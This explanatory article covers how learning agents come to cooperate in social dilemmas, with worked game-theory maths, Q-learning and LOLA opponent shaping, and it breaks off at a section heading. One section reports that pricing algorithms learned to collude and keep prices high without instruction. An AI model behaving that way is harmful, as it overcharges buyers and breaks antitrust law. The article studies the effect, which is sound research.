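# How learning agents come to cooperate: training methods, conditions and the aims that result

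## Social dilemmas, repeated games and learning agents

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. In a fishery, for example, a boat that takes more fish earns more, but when every boat does so, the stock collapses. Computer scientists face the same problem when they train several programs together, each to raise its own score. The programs often settle on behaviour that leaves them all with lower scores than they could have had. Researchers who study learned cooperation try to explain this outcome and find training methods that avoid it. They use models from game theory and methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, improves by trial and error.

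### One round and many

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised around 1950. Two players independently and simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are the most common in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. The first number in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the co-player's.

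| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the best reply whatever the other does, and two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, and it is the only one when the game is played once.

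In theory, repetition gives players a reason to cooperate only when nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that the game ends at round 100, defecting in that round has no later consequences, so both defect. Round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play exactly 100 rounds, however, the pair did not defect throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts John Nash's reply that a game without a fixed end is a different game, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

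The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is either the probability that another round follows or the weight a player puts on a payoff one round later. The mathematics is the same in both cases. A payoff of x in every round is worth x + dx + d²x + … = x/(1 − d).

Take first a co-player who cooperates until the other defects once and then defects for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Steady cooperation against it is worth 3/(1 − d). A defection brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation holds if

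3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. A player who defects against it once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 followed by 0, instead of the 3 followed by 3 from steady cooperation. Payoffs from the third round on are the same either way, so the player gains nothing by defecting once if 3 + 3d ≥ 5, that is, if d is at least 2/3. Defecting forever yields the same as it does against grim trigger, so deterring it requires only d ≥ 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation gives the 2/3 threshold again, and no other plan can do better than these because tit-for-tat's response depends only on the previous move. Tit-for-tat therefore needs d ≥ 2/3 to deter every kind of defection.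 This is higher than the threshold for grim trigger because the punishment is shorter, so players must care more about the future for it to deter them. Still, neither threshold is demanding. If d is the probability that the game continues after each round, thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 correspond to games that last two and three rounds on average.

Patient players will not necessarily cooperate. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoff that leaves each with at least what it could secure alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that for any fraction of rounds between none and all, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in exactly that fraction. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of d, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. Equilibrium analysis can therefore show that cooperation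 would be stable once reached, but not whether learning will reach it.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the outcome of learning can depend heavily on the starting point. Two learning agents share an environment that each act of defection makes more likely to collapse. The model replaces noisy trial and error with deterministic equations, so one can trace where every initial pair of strategies leads. With a discount factor below 0.7, all starting points led to full defection, and above 0.85, all led to full cooperation. Between those values, both outcomes were stable. Near the boundary between the starting points that led to cooperation and those that led to defection, a tiny difference in one agent's initial inclination to cooperate determined the outcome for both. These thresholds are specific to this game, where the threat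 of collapse, not retaliation, makes cooperation worthwhile.

### Tit-for-tat and strategies with a short memory

With so many equilibria, theory is little help in choosing a strategy. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies by experiment, inviting people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and having every program play every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defects first, answers defection at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the co-player does, and is easy for others to understand.

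The result has held up, within limits. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. When 1% of moves were random errors, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies, no program from the original tournament finished higher than 16th, and most of the strategies ranked above that had been tuned by an optimisation algorithm. Axelrod's entrants also knew the outcome of the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit-for-tat. A strategy's score always depends partly on its opponents, and the same is true of trained agents.

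Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that it depends only on what both players did in the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, usually written CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the player's own move comes first. A memory-one strategy can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* adds a fifth number, listed first, for the opening move.

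| Strategy | After CC, CD, DC, DD | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Ignores the past |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperates only while both have cooperated |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copies the co-player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | As tit-for-tat, but overlooks a third of defections |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3, changes it after 1 or 0 |

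The last two strategies are known for coping well with mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident occurs. In a long game, however rare the accidents, their average payoff drifts from 3 towards that of two players choosing at random, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Overlooking some defections stops the retaliation. The share of one third comes from a formula for the greatest generosity that stingier strategies cannot exploit to do better than tit-for-tat would (the Stanford Encyclopedia's text has 25%, but its own formula yields 1/3 at these payoffs). With win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect for one round after an accident, get a poor result and switch back to cooperating. However, the strategy cooperates with a permanent defector every other round. Press and Dyson's *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies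 that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) describes extortion strategies, also in this family, which make cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

A reinforcement learner starts with an arbitrary strategy and improves it, whereas Axelrod's contestants wrote theirs by hand. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and adjustable parameters determine that rule. The four probabilities of a memory-one strategy can serve as a complete policy. In a game with pictures, a neural network turns the image into a probability for each possible action. After every action, the agent receives a reward and a new observation. The return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + dr₁ + d²r₂ + …, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the average return.

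One way of doing this is to follow a gradient. Suppose an agent plays single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates with probability p, while its co-player cooperates with probability q. Its expected payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −(1 + q), so the payoff falls by 1 + q for each unit increase in p. A gradient step moves p slightly in the direction that raises the payoff. Since the slope is negative for every q, each step makes cooperation less likely. A real agent doesn't have this formula, so it estimates the slope from experience, making actions more probable when they were followed by a higher return than usual and less probable when they were followed by a lower one.

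The other common ingredient is a value estimate, a running guess at the return that will follow a given action in a given situation. Suppose an agent values cooperating at 2. It cooperates, receives 3, and reaches a situation where it values the best action at 4. With d = 0.9, the return estimated from this experience is 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its old estimate a tenth of the way toward this figure, to 2.46. Over many repetitions, later rewards come to affect the values of the earlier actions that led to them. An agent can act on these estimates directly, usually choosing the action with the highest value and occasionally trying another, or it can use them to make its gradient steps less noisy.

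Both procedures work best when the environment does not change. Against a co-player with a fixed policy, training amounts to a search for the best reply, and a patient agent that meets a fixed tit-for-tat player can learn to cooperate by trial and error. A co-player that is also learning changes its policy. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, note that to the agent this looks like a change in the environment. An action that earned 3 last week may earn nothing now, although the rules are the same, and the agent's old value estimates are then out of date. In their experiments, Leibo and colleagues dealt with this by continually discarding old experience, but the agents did not reason about one another's learning. Such agents, which improve their own return and treat co-players as a fixed part of the environment, are called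 independent learners. In the prisoner's dilemma they usually end up defecting.

Learning agents that share a single team reward do not face a social dilemma, because whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. They still have to coordinate by finding matching behaviour, and each must work out what its own actions contributed to the common result. Separate rewards introduce conflict, to varying degrees. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the friend whose choice they attend gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they split up, both get nothing. They disagree about where to meet, but neither gains by leaving the other stranded. In a social dilemma, an agent can gain at its partner's expense by not cooperating, and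 better coordination does not remove that temptation. Learned cooperation here refers to agents with separate rewards learning to cooperate in social dilemmas.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, but overfishing consists of a season's worth of decisions, each harmless by itself. To model such cases, Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, which are games played over many time steps in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. In one of their examples, Gathering, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 each and grow back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam, and a rival that takes two hits leaves the game for a time. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. No single action is defined as defection. A policy counts as more aggressive the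 more often it fires, and the researcher has to choose the thresholds that separate cooperators from defectors.

To test whether such a game is a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents under conditions that produced peaceful policies and others under conditions that produced aggressive ones. They then paired the policies in every combination and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table like the one above. The game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other, and if there is a motive to defect. That motive may be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one) or fear (mutual defection yields more than being the only cooperator). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Where Gathering met the conditions, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma.

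The table does not show how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Wolfpack, the companion game, two agents hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Some versions of it also reduce to a prisoner's dilemma. Yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection increased in Gathering and decreased in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, whereas hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. An agent may therefore fail to cooperate because defection pays better or because it never learned how to cooperate, and its score alone does not show which. Games of this type remain a standard test bed. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a suite of them to run faster and checked each for the incentives of a dilemma.

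### When cooperation emerges and when it persists

Cooperation emerges when training produces it from a non-cooperative start, and it persists when further training, noise or new partners do not undo it. Even in a simple system, conditions that sustain cooperation can fail to produce it. Barfuss and colleagues slowly changed the discount factor while their agents went on learning. The agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83 as the factor rose, but kept cooperating until about 0.7 as it fell. Between these values, agents that already cooperated continued to do so, but defecting agents did not learn to cooperate. An experiment in that range would make the conditions look far more favourable to cooperation if it started with cooperators than if it started with defectors.

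Cooperation can also decay without any change in the conditions. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator behaves like its neighbours and scores the same, so selection does not keep unconditional cooperators rare. Once they become common by chance, defectors can exploit them. According to *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, this neutral drift means that none of the many equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable.

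Two agents that have trained together may cooperate through habits that only they share, which can make it hard for them to cooperate with new partners. Researchers therefore distinguish self-play, in which an agent meets copies of itself or its training partners, from cross-play, in which it meets agents with a separate training history. A high score in self-play is evidence that cooperation emerged, but only cross-play can show whether the agents still cooperate with new partners.

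## Why independent learners usually defect, and when they do not

Two independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually begin with policies close to random. Against a co-player who cooperates half the time regardless of history, cooperating earns an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 a round and defecting earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Because the co-player does not react, the agent's move has no effect on later rounds, and defecting is better by 1.5 after every history. The first gradient step therefore lowers all four cooperation probabilities of a memory-one policy by the same amount. The co-player is in the same position, so it also cooperates less.

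The gain from defecting shrinks as cooperation becomes rarer, but it does not disappear. Once both agents defect, an agent that tries cooperating alone earns 0 instead of 1. Random trials by both agents hardly help. If each cooperates by chance in one round out of ten, cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 1.4, so the more an agent experiments, the more evidence it gathers against cooperation.

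Reciprocity would change the calculation. Suppose the co-player is more likely to cooperate after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected, and let r stand for the difference between the two probabilities. For tit-for-tat r is 1, and for a random policy it is 0. While both players cooperate about half the time, cooperating now costs the agent 1.5 on average and raises the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round by r. The co-player's cooperation is worth 3.5 to the agent, the average of 3 − 0 and 5 − 1. Cooperating therefore pays if

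3.5 × d × r > 1.5.

With d = 0.9, r must exceed 0.48. Random policies start with r at zero, and neither learner has a reason to move away from zero, because reciprocating lowers a learner's reward unless its partner already reciprocates.

The argument applies equally to a policy with four parameters and one with billions, and language models trained on their own rewards can fail in the same way. It assumes that each gradient step treats the co-player's policy as fixed, although the co-player is about to take a step of its own. A designer can change this, for example by using LOLA, an algorithm covered in the next section that takes the co-player's step into account.

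### Experiments with independent learners

Most experiments on this problem use Q-learning, in which agents act on the value estimates described earlier, known as Q-values. Q-learning needs no model of its environment, so it suits repeated games against an unknown opponent. Sandholm and Crites (1996) applied it in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, when most research on reinforcement learning concerned single agents or agents with the same interests. Their learners could base their choices on the players' earlier moves, which made reciprocity possible. The learners found the best reply to a fixed tit-for-tat player, but had more trouble against another learner.

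An obvious possible explanation for defection is that independent learners ignore the co-player's actions. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every combination of actions and count the co-player's past choices. The games were not social dilemmas, because both agents always received the same reward. In the simplest one, two agents each picked one of two options and earned 10 if they matched and 0 if they did not. Over 100 trials, both kinds of learner soon coordinated, and the joint-action learners did only slightly better. To choose an action, a joint-action learner averages its values over what it expects the co-player to do, and the result is nearly the same as the value an independent learner estimates directly.

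A harder game had three options. The agents earned 10 if both chose the first or both chose the third, and a smaller reward if both chose the middle one. If one chose the first and the other the third, both were penalized. With a penalty of 100 and a co-player that is still exploring at random, the first and third options each earn (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average. Both agents therefore settled on the middle option almost every time. The smaller the penalty, the more often they reached one of the two best outcomes. Neither agent in this game can gain at the other's expense, yet a partner's random exploration is enough to make the options that could lead to the best outcomes earn less on average than the middle one. In a social dilemma, agents face this difficulty as well as the temptation to defect.

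In Gathering and Wolfpack, two games that Leibo and colleagues designed, the temptation to defect depended on the environment. Each agent trained its own neural network to estimate Q-values. In Gathering, the experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit twice, and measured how often the agents fired after 40 million training steps. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce and removals were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it.

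In Wolfpack, the agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was higher, or when an agent could share in the reward from further away. Some agents learned to meet first and then go after the prey together, and others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

Agents in these games are sometimes peaceful because they face no dilemma. When apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing a rival. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary learners turn to conflict when the environment makes it profitable than that they learn to resist the temptation to defect.

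Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack. This was unexpected, because in the theory of repeated games, players who care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, an agent loses time for picking apples while it aims at its rival, and benefits only later, when the rival is away. Patience favours whatever brings the most reward in the long run, which is cooperation only if the co-players or the environment punish defection.

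Agents defected less when they trained on a store of a million steps of past experience instead of 100,000. In Gathering, extra experience of the other agent helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves to coordinate. As with network size, a change in what agents can learn favours the behaviour that was harder to learn before.

### How Q-learners can leave mutual defection

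Independent learners sometimes escape mutual defection. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners that start by always defecting can learn to play win-stay, lose-shift. The learners remember only the last round, which has four possible outcomes. A table of eight Q-values, one for each of the two actions after each outcome, therefore describes the whole policy, and the agent takes the action with the higher value. Both players use and update the same table.

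The experiments used a mild dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 3.6, mutual defection 2, defecting on a cooperator 3.8 and cooperating with a defector 1.8, and the discount factor is 0.6. With these numbers, endless mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and endless mutual cooperation 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. Alternating between the two, beginning with defection, is worth (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.5. The theorem for learners that never explore then has these conditions:

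- The game begins after a round of mutual defection, and in every situation the table favours defection.
- The starting value of cooperating after mutual defection lies between 5 and 6.5.
- The starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 6.5 and 9, and above the starting value of defecting after mutual defection.
- The discount factor is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium, which here means above 0.125.

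The starting values are optimistic, meaning they are higher than the returns from the agents' current behaviour. Suppose that after mutual defection the table gives 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and after mutual cooperation it gives 8 for defecting and 7.5 for cooperating. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learners go through the following steps.

| Rounds | What both players do | What happens to the values |
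|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect every time | The value of defecting after mutual defection sinks from 7 towards 5, and drops below 6 |
| 18–23 | Cooperate after mutual defection, defect after mutual cooperation | The value of defecting after mutual cooperation sinks from 8 towards 6.5, and drops below 7.5 |
| From 24 | Cooperate every time | The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs from 7.5 towards 9 |

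At the start, the players learn only that defecting is worse than they estimated. The first update uses the target 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 and moves the estimate from 7 to 6.92. After 17 rounds it has fallen below 6, and cooperation, which neither player has tried, now has the higher estimate. Both try it in the same round and each earns 3.6. The table still rates defection higher after mutual cooperation, so the players alternate between defecting and cooperating together until the estimate for defection falls below that for cooperation there too. In the two remaining situations, where one player cooperated and the other defected, the table has rated defection higher all along. The players therefore cooperate after identical moves and defect after different ones, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift.

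Two features of the set-up make this possible. If the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection had started below 5, defection would never have looked worse and the players would have kept defecting. When Bertrand and colleagues broke each of the conditions on the starting values in turn, the learners failed to reach win-stay, lose-shift. The shared table, which the proof assumes, matters as much because it makes both players switch in the same round. A player who switched alone would earn 1.8, less than the 2 from mutual defection, and its estimate for cooperation would fall.

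Real learners explore, so a second theorem covers learners that take the lower-valued action with a small probability. If that probability and the learning rate are small enough, they reach a cooperative policy with probability arbitrarily close to 1. "Cooperative" here includes the intermediate policy from the table, under which they cooperate only every other round. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate.

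The result does not hold for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gets 5, then 1 from a round of mutual defection, and then both players return to cooperation. Steady cooperation gives 3 in each of those two rounds. With discount factor d, defecting is unprofitable only if 5 + d ≤ 3 + 3d, which no d below 1 satisfies. One round of punishment is too weak to offset so large a temptation. With the milder payoffs, the condition is 3.8 + 2d ≤ 3.6 + 3.6d, which gives the threshold of 0.125.

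A neural network's initial value estimates depend on random weights, so designers cannot set them by hand as they can in a table. Bertrand and colleagues therefore trained a network against a random opponent before it played itself. A random opponent cooperates half the time, so defecting against it earns 2.9 a round. The network learned to defect always, but its value estimates also rose above the 2 a round that mutual defection earns. In self-play, mutual defection fell short of those estimates, and the network moved to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations, with exploration falling from one half to one in a hundred.

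### When the cooperators are sellers

Competing sellers also face a social dilemma. Each gains customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if everyone keeps prices high. Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion. It harms buyers, and antitrust law forbids it. The dilemma matters in practice because pricing software is widespread. Bertrand and colleagues report that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used it by 2015.

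In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano (who also co-wrote the proof above) and three other economists simulated Q-learning programs that set prices in competition with one another. As Bertrand and colleagues summarise it, the programs learned to sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing each other. A seller that undercuts its rivals meets low prices in return, so the extra sales are not worth it. Nobody had instructed the programs to do this. Field evidence is consistent with this result. After 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software that learns, and Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. If the software had just been better at estimating demand, a station should have gained even when its competitors had not adopted it.

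High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to reciprocate. Q-learners without memory cannot punish a rival, because they keep no record of what it did. In later theoretical work, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed that such learners have no truly cooperative equilibrium. At some exploration rates and payoffs, however, they stay near a point where cooperating and defecting have the same estimated value, and they cooperate part of the time.

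Independent learners can alternate between cooperation and defection when they explore unevenly, with each mostly updating its payoff estimate for the action it currently prefers. While both defect, the estimate for defection falls towards the low payoff of mutual defection, until cooperation looks better and both switch. While both cooperate, rare trials of defection earn the highest payoff and slowly raise the estimate for defection, until it looks better again. A learner that tried both actions equally often would find that defecting always earns more. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues asked in a 2023 paper whether algorithmic collusion is "genuine or spurious".

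Buyers pay too much under both kinds of collusion, but only the spurious kind should break down if the software is changed to explore more thoroughly. A seller using that software would discover that it can profitably undercut rivals who never retaliate, but that undercutting is unprofitable when rivals do retaliate.

The theorem on win-stay, lose-shift is relevant to this dispute but does not settle it. The learners reach a genuine equilibrium, in which a defection brings a round of punishment and no player gains by departing from the strategy. They get there because their inflated expectations fall in an order that happens to lead to this strategy, and because two copies of one program change their behavior together, not because they discover that reciprocity brings higher rewards. Sellers that bought the same software might be in a similar situation if their programs also started from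 the same values and met the same conditions. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues does not cover sellers with different programs, and their game has two moves rather than a range of prices.

### Learning rate, exploration and noise

Bertrand and colleagues also tested how the learning rate and exploration rate affect the escape from defection. For each combination, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds from optimistic starting values. Cooperation was likely when both rates were low. When the agents took their less favoured action 20% of the time, no run ended in cooperation. A high learning rate lets one unlucky round change an estimated value a lot, and frequent exploration produces many such rounds, so the values no longer fall in the order that the escape requires.

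Learning itself also adds randomness, because each agent sees only a sample of what its co-player might do. The deterministic model by Barfuss and colleagues, described earlier, leaves out this noise, and in it the starting point determines the outcome. In a 2023 simulation study, Barfuss and Meylahn restored the noise and concluded that it promotes cooperation. Their two learners had separate tables and, according to Bertrand and colleagues, kept switching strategies but spent most of the time in win-stay, lose-shift. Q-learners can therefore cooperate without a shared table, although the guarantee of cooperation requires one. Learners with separate tables also leave cooperation and return to it, whereas those with a shared table reach it and stay.

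Exploration can also remove the dependence on the starting point. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, a group that includes Barfuss, analysed actor-critic learners, which keep a policy and a set of value estimates side by side and use the estimates to adjust the policy. A bonus for unpredictability, with weight η, keeps the agents exploring. Let p be the probability of cooperating, let z be the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and let D be the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. The policy then changes according to

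dz/dt = D − ηz.

The term D pushes the policy towards the better action, and the term −ηz pulls it back towards an even choice. This pull makes an action's past advantages fade over a time of about 1/η instead of counting forever, so a strong preference lasts only if the action keeps proving better. The policy stops changing when z = D/η.

The game in this study is a prisoner's dilemma with an environment that can collapse. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the co-player 5. If either player defects, the environment collapses and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. When both nearly always defect, a lone cooperator loses 1 without preventing the collapse, so D is about −1. If η is 0.5, the policy settles near z = −2, or 12% cooperation. If η is 1.5, the same D would put p at 34%. At that rate, both players cooperate often enough to preserve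 the environment some of the time. This raises the value of cooperating, which raises p further, and so on until they cooperate almost always.

With a discount factor of 0.9, about half of all starting points led to cooperation at η = 0.5, and all of them did at η = 1.5. Far more exploration undid the gain, because the pull towards an even choice also weakens a preference for cooperation. At η = 5.5, the equation puts p near one half. The incentive to cooperate came from the threat of collapse. Exploration gave cooperation no payoff advantage at any setting, but it helped agents respond to that incentive when their earlier habits had kept them from doing so. In this model, the value estimates are always accurate for the current policies because they adjust much faster than the policies do.

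Noisier estimates can reverse the result. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting on a cooperator paid 1 plus an amount that the experimenters varied from 0.10 to 0.40, and the cooperator lost that amount. One neural network made the decisions for all 900 agents and learned from all their experience, so they were not strictly independent learners. Exploration declined over 95,000 training steps, which were followed by a 5,000-step test without learning. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation fell steadily with more exploration during training, and it fell faster where defection was more tempting.

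Training remained stable as exploration increased, but the network's values for cooperating and defecting drew closer together until it barely distinguished between them. Weng and Lee attribute this to missing information. The network's input contained only the last moves of an agent and its neighbours. A neighbour's defection is often a random trial early in training and more likely to reflect the neighbour's policy later, but the network could not distinguish the two from that input. When Weng and Lee added the current level of exploration and the progress of training to the input, cooperation rose slightly with exploration instead of falling. Adding only one of the two helped over part of the exploration range.

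Weng and Lee's other explanation, that cooperation collapses because so many agents share one network, has weaker support. When they divided the agents into ten random groups with a network each, the decline levelled off at high exploration. But the divided population cooperated far less to begin with, and they had to set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network. The low starting level fits the proof for two Q-learners, in which both players can switch together only because they share a table. Sharing may make cooperation easier to reach, whatever its effect on stability.

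Cooperation varied with exploration in almost the same way on the grid, on a modular network and on a random network in which everyone had four neighbours. But on a small-world network, which combines local links with a few long-distance ones, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

The two studies of 2026 differ in their environments as well as in the accuracy of the estimates. In the model with the collapsing environment, defection destroys the defector's own future rewards, so an agent that tries cooperating at the right moment learns that it brings more reward. On the grid, only the neighbours' reactions can make cooperation worthwhile, and random moves obscure those reactions. Geng and colleagues caution that in games where cooperation takes a sequence of actions, randomness in single steps may not produce a different course of behaviour and may disrupt one that the agents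 have already learned. For example, a wolf that waits beside the prey for its partner has to stand still for many steps in a row, and a few random moves are enough to spoil the hunt.

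## Shaping how a co-player learns

What a co-player learns depends partly on how the agent behaves towards it. Independent learners ignore this, but an agent that takes it into account can choose its behaviour to steer the co-player's learning in a direction the agent prefers. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two agents' interests partly agree.

### How LOLA works

The first algorithm of this kind was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player will take one gradient step of size a to raise its own return, and tries to raise

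V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + a × ∂V₂/∂θ₂).

For small a, this leads the agent to follow

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + a × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the independent learner's gradient. In the added term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent gains from a change in the co-player's policy, and the second derivative is how the agent's policy affects the co-player's next learning step. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* explains that their product measures how the agent can alter that step to its own advantage. The complete derivative has a third term, for how the agent's best update changes once the co-player has taken its step. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on the shaping.

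A small example shows when the added term helps. Take a = 0.1 and a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which agent 1 cooperates with probability x and agent 2 with probability y. Their expected payoffs are

V₁ = 1 − x + 4y − xy and V₂ = 1 − y + 4x − xy.

At x = y = 0.5, the plain gradient for x is −(1 + y) = −1.5. Agent 1 would gain 4 − x = 3.5 for each unit increase in y. But agent 2's own slope is −(1 + x), so agent 2 learns to defect faster the more agent 1 cooperates, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The second derivative of agent 2's payoff with respect to x and y is therefore −1, and shaping adds 0.1 × 3.5 × (−1) = −0.35 to agent 1's gradient. As a result, agent 1 abandons cooperation faster than it would as an independent learner.

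Now let the game last for many rounds and let agent 1 respond to what happened. It cooperates with probability k after agent 2 has cooperated, and never after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2 still cooperates with probability y regardless of history. Agent 1 then cooperates in a share ky of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 − ky + 4y − ky² and V₂ = 1 − y + 4ky − ky².

The table compares the two cases when all the probabilities are 0.5.

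| | Single round, gradient for x | Repeated game, gradient for k |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Agent 1's gain per unit of y | 3.5 | 3 |
| Effect on agent 2's slope | −1 | 3 |
| Added term | −0.35 | +0.9 |
| Total | −1.85 | +0.15 |

In the repeated game, reciprocating still lowers agent 1's payoff under agent 2's current policy, so the plain gradient is negative. But a higher k makes cooperation more rewarding for agent 2, which then learns to cooperate more. This future benefit to agent 1 outweighs the loss, so k grows. (With the term that LOLA drops, the total would be 0.05 instead of 0.15.) Even at k = 0, where agent 1 does not reciprocate, the added term of 1.2 outweighs the plain gradient of −0.75. LOLA gives agents an incentive to begin reciprocating that independent learners lack, but only if their behaviour can respond to history.

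Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on agents with memory-one policies and a discount factor of 0.96. They used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, while pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. About 81% of the LOLA agents' play was consistent with tit-for-tat, against 21% for the independent learners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such results as the spontaneous rediscovery of strategies from game theory, since the algorithm contains no instruction to reciprocate.

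The same group also used the Coin Game, a standard test in later work. A red and a blue agent move on a three-by-three grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour.

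### Mistaken assumptions about the co-player

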